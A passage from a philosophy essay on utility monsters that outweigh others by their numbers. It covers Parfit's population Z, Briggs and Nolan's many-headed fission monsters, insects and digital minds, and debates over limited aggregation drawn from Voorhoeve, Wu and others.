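The post does not address this difference because it uses "utilitarianism" for any way of choosing actions that relies on a utility function, including one that gives animals no weight. Utilitarians in the usual sense must give animals some weight. People who put humans first often think humans have a higher moral status, and someone with that view has no reason to sacrifice a village to a being that merely gains more from each meal. They may find it harder to explain what they would owe to Parfit's "god-like being", whose status might be as far above ours as ours is above a nematode's.

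## Groups that outweigh others by their numbers

The 10,000 Anns took nearly all the cake because each got more out of a slice than a Ben would. A group whose members gain no more than anyone else can also outweigh others because it has so many members. Parfit brought up Nozick's monster to compare it with such a group.

### Population Z

Parfit's Repugnant Conclusion, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Repugnant Conclusion*, is that for any population of at least ten billion people who all live very well, there must be some much larger population that would be better, other things being equal, even though its members' lives are barely worth living. Anyone who ranks populations by total well-being has to accept this, because enough tiny amounts of well-being add up to more than any large amount. Parfit called the larger population Z, and described its people as never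 suffering but having only muzak and potatoes.

Parfit calls Z "another Utility Monster". Its greater sum of happiness comes from the number of lives rather than, as in Nozick's case, the quality of one. Parfit thinks we can imagine Z, since we can imagine a life of muzak and potatoes and then a great many such lives. Utilitarians therefore can't dismiss Z with his objection that Nozick's monster is unimaginable.

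Stroppa doubts that Z is any easier to picture. The economist Ng argued in 1989 that we cannot imagine the enormous number of people the Repugnant Conclusion needs, and Stroppa considers such arguments about as strong as Parfit's against Nozick. Parfit has one advantage, because we can fully picture a single life in Z, though not the number of lives, whereas we cannot picture even one life of superhuman bliss. But he loses that advantage against Stroppa's mundane, very long-lived monster, since to imagine it we only have to repeat ordinary years, much as we repeat ordinary lives to arrive at Z.

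Choosing Z sacrifices no one, because the choice is about who will exist. A utilitarian with a fixed stock of resources would not choose Z anyway. Suppose a life with x units of resources has a value of √x − c, so that it is worth living only when x exceeds c². If n people share X units equally, their total is √(nX) − cn, which is largest when each person gets 4c², four times the minimum for a life worth living. Adding more people after that lowers the total, which falls towards zero as their lives become barely worth living. Z can have the larger total only if it also has far more resources.

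Size alone does not turn a group of existing people into a monster by Ponthiere's measure either. Numbers cause problems when we can help only one group or the other, when newcomers shrink everybody's equal share, or when it is unclear how many people there are.

### One body, a hundred eaters

Philosophers of personal identity often imagine a person dividing in two, for example when surgeons transplant each half of a brain into a different body. Each resulting person seems to be the original, yet they are not the same person as each other. David Lewis avoided the contradiction by saying that there were two people all along, who shared a body until the operation. Briggs and Nolan (2015), in *Utility Monsters for the Fission Age*, ask what happens when someone who accepts Lewis's view also wants to maximise the well-being of persons.

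Briggs and Nolan imagine six apparent people sharing a cherry pie. The first sixth of the pie gives an eater 32 units of enjoyment, and each further sixth gives half as much as the one before, so a whole pie gives 63. Next week, doctors will divide one of the six into a hundred people. On Lewis's view, those hundred people already exist and share one body. If that body eats the whole pie, instead of everyone taking a sixth, the other five people lose 32 units each, or 160 in total, while the hundred gain 31 each, or 3,100 in total. Briggs and Nolan call such a being a many-headed utility monster.

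Maximising the average gives the same answer. With equal slices, all 105 people get 32 units, so the average is 32. If the eater who becomes a hundred people takes everything, the total is 6,300 and the average is 60. The preprint compares 29.52 with 16, but these figures do not fit its assumptions. The example would also work with smaller numbers. An eater about to become three people would get a second slice, taken from another eater, and one about to become 33 would get the whole pie.

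None of the hundred people enjoys pie more than anyone else does, though to others at the table they look like Nozick's monster, a single body that gets a hundred times as much enjoyment from every slice. The result also doesn't depend on what happens after the operation, because they will have digested the pie by then.

Lewis's Methuselah is a worse case. Ponthiere treated him as one person with a long life, but in Lewis's original story his memories and character change completely every 137 years, and each 137-year stretch counts as a different person. If time is infinitely divisible, infinitely many of these people overlap at his 300th birthday party. Two ordinary guests, Bill and Ted, then make no difference to average well-being, so years of misery for them in a diamond mine would be justified if a diamond from it gave Methuselah the slightest joy.

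Briggs and Nolan also describe a counterpart to Z. A patient who has had a happy life has a week left to live, and a hospital machine can divide the patient into two people who will spend that week in pain. Over a whole life, each would be a little more than half as well off as the undivided patient. Because the happy past counts towards both lives, the total rises, and it rises again with each further division. If each division leaves people 60 per cent as well off as before, ten rounds turn one life worth 100 into 1,024 lives worth about 0.6 each, with a total of about 619. Every one of these people would have been better off without the machine. That is arguably not true of the people in Z, who would otherwise not have lived.

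Briggs and Nolan think the most promising solution is to measure the well-being of person-stages, where a stage is a person during a short stretch of time. Six stages eat the pie, so each should get a sixth, however many people share one of the stages. But the order of events in a life then no longer seems to matter. Many people think that a life which improves from a destitute childhood to a contented old age is better than the same life in reverse, although the stages are equally good. Briggs and Nolan reply that this preference may be a mistake, or that how well off a stage is may depend partly on other stages of the same life. The objection matters little to a utilitarian who cares only about experiences as they occur.

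Lewis's simpler suggestion was to count people who share a body at a given moment as one. Briggs and Nolan object that this measures well-being at that moment, while a utilitarian wants the world to be better over all time. Another option is to deny that the hundred people exist before the operation. A determined utilitarian could also accept the result and insist that people matter equally even if they share a body for a while.

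Counting stages seems like the right answer to the pie case, because our discomfort comes from suspecting that we have counted one pleasure a hundred times. But it doesn't solve the problem raised by Z, whose members have separate bodies and separate pleasures.

### Insects and digital minds

Some authors have proposed insects and digital minds as real or foreseeable groups of this kind. Sebo (2023), in *The Rebugnant Conclusion*, argues that utilitarians should prefer a large population of insects to a small population of humans if the insects would have more well-being in total. He thinks we may still put humans first for now, because we know little about how to make insects' lives go well and because humanity's survival may determine how many beings can flourish later. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, consider conscious computer minds, which could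 multiply as fast as someone can build the hardware. Their numbers would add to "the collective strength of their claims" even if each counted for no more than a human being. If they shared equally in a universal basic income, the payment could fall below what a human needs to survive, and with equal votes they could control the tax system. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)*, objects that Shulman and Bostrom define "super-beneficiaries" as individuals who are better than any human at turning resources into well-being, but then list rapid copying as a way to produce them. The objection is fair, because minds that merely outnumber us resemble Z, while minds that get more well-being from each unit of electricity resemble the Anns.

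### Setting small claims aside

The main alternative to adding up all claims is limited aggregation, which lets us add many smaller claims together against a larger one only if each smaller claim is serious enough to be relevant to the larger one. Mann (2026) calls this the Relevance View and places it between aggregation and non-aggregation.

Voorhoeve (2014), in *How should we aggregate competing claims?*, wants to explain two common judgements. We should save a large number of people from being permanently bedridden rather than save one from death, but we should save one from death rather than spare any number of people a very minor harm. Tomlin sets out Voorhoeve's principle clause by clause in *On Limited Aggregation*. In outline:

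1. Everyone whose well-being is at stake has a claim to help, and claims compete when we cannot satisfy them all.
2. A claim is stronger the more its holder would gain, and the worse off the holder is to begin with.
3. A claim is relevant only if it is strong enough compared with the strongest claim competing with it.
4. We should satisfy the greatest sum of relevant claims, weighted by their strength.

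Zhang (2024), in *Individualist Theories and Interpersonal Aggregation*, objects that the philosopher T. M. Scanlon wrote of "relevance" between harms without saying what it consists in, which leaves unexplained why a claim should drop out altogether when a much stronger one is present. Voorhoeve answers, as Hart reports in *Limited Aggregation’s Non-Fatal Non-Dilemma*, by appealing to what a person may permissibly prefer. Nobody may put saving their own finger ahead of saving a stranger's life, so a claim to a finger is irrelevant to a claim to life. Likewise, each of a million people with headaches ought to give way to a dying person, and it is hard to see how they gain a complaint by being considered as a group.

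This rationale also keeps our claims to life relevant against the lone monster's. A person is presumably permitted to prefer staying alive to giving a stranger even an enormous benefit, so our claims pass Voorhoeve's test. If relevance depended only on ratios, a being that stood to gain a thousand times what a life is worth to us would make our lives as irrelevant as headaches. No number of us could then outweigh it, which is awkward because under utilitarianism a large enough population could.

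### A minute each, a million times over

In *Justifiability to each person*, Parfit (2003) argued against the idea that small benefits don't count. Suppose we ought to give one person another year of life rather than give any number of others one more minute each, and that we face this choice once for each person in a community of 1,051,201 people. If we choose the year every time, everyone gains a year but misses out on 1,051,200 minutes, or two years. Everyone therefore gets a year less than if we had chosen the minutes every time.

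Parfit concludes that the original claim is false, though it seems plausible. His argument is powerful because each person does worse by their own standards, so he doesn't have to weigh one person's loss against another's gain. But it relies on the assumption that if the whole series of choices is a mistake, each choice in it is too.

Joe Horton has pressed a related argument about risk. Almost everyone agrees that we may drive to the shop to buy someone an aspirin, although there is a tiny chance of killing a pedestrian. If enough people do this, we can expect them to cure a vast number of headaches at the cost of one death, which is the exchange that limited aggregation forbids. Wu, in *Aggregation and Reductio*, shows that the difficulty remains without any risk. Assume that 20 arms outweigh one life and 20 fingers outweigh one arm, but that no number of fingers outweighs a life. A rescuer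 then faces three choices, each involving different people:

| Day | Choice | What the rescuer should save |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | 2 lives or 40 arms | 40 arms |
| Tuesday | 80 arms or 1,600 fingers | 1,600 fingers |
| Wednesday | 3,200 fingers or 1 life | 1 life |

By Wednesday evening, the rescuer has saved one life, 40 arms and 1,600 fingers. The opposite choices would have saved twice as many of each.

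Wu nevertheless defends limited aggregation. What we should do at a single choice, which series of choices we should make and which final outcome is best are separate questions, and Wu argues that the principles connecting them also fail in other cases. It seems that you must suffer one more second of great pain to spare a hundred people an hour of it. But if you accept the same exchange often enough, you will have given up decades of your life, and morality does not seem to require that. Wu argues that we can judge each choice by its own effects or judge the whole plan, and that the arguments against limited aggregation work only if both methods apply to the same case.

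Wu also suggests that planning may be appropriate when our choices keep affecting the same person, but not when each choice affects a different person. In Parfit's community, the same million people are affected every time, so a supporter of limited aggregation could plan ahead and hand out the minutes, but still give the dying person a year when the choice comes up only once.

The drawback is that the right choice today depends on what we will be choosing later. Horton objects that a rescuer's duty on Monday should not change because the rescuer has a weak heart and might not live until Tuesday. Another worry is that a health service, which makes decisions for the same population year after year, would have reason to plan, and planning might bring its decisions close to the utilitarian ones. Limited aggregation would then differ from utilitarianism mainly in one-off emergencies.

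In *Foundations for Non-Aggregative Ethics*, Wu argues against the compromise itself. The argument concerns a googol of people, more than there are atoms in the observable universe, who have to wait a few minutes for a show to start because the stage manager was chatting. If the delay matters enormously, our intuitions about large crowds are badly wrong, and we should not rely on them to justify ignoring headaches. If it hardly matters, the interests of separate people apparently do not add up, even when nothing important competes with them. Wu prefers the second answer and compares moral importance to sprinting ability. Two slow runners have no combined ability that we could measure against Usain Bolt's. Someone who feels that the muzak and potatoes in Z do not add up either has a reason to doubt totals altogether, a more radical position than Voorhoeve's.

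### When every member has a serious claim

Limited aggregation still allows a crowd to outweigh one person when each member of the crowd has a great deal at stake. Parfit (2017), in *Responses*, imagines doctors who can give one person twenty more years of life or give a thousand other people five more years each. He argues that the thousand could reasonably reject a principle that favoured the one. Voorhoeve's principle would presumably also favour the thousand, because five years of life is a serious claim even next to twenty, and together they would gain 5,000 years rather than 20.

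So the view protects humans from being outweighed by ants, if each ant has very little at stake compared with a human life. It does not protect the five people who lose their pie, because a gain of 31 units is clearly relevant to a loss of 32. Nor would it protect humans from being outweighed by a vast number of digital minds who need the same electricity to stay alive. It is harder to say how the view applies to Z, since people who might never exist may have no claims at all.

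To block these crowds too, we would have to say that numbers do not count even when the claims are equal. John Taurek accepted this, and as Zhang explains, he would flip a coin to decide between saving one person and saving several. Few people can believe that when a billion lives might be lost on the toss. Wu's theory avoids it without adding anything up. If we save Alice and let Bob and Carol die, we can justify this to Bob by what Alice had at stake, but we cannot use her stake again to justify it to Carol. The larger group therefore wins even on Wu's theory, which bears out Briggs and Nolan's warning that Kantians and virtue ethicists may face their own utility monsters once they allow that helping more people is better than helping fewer.
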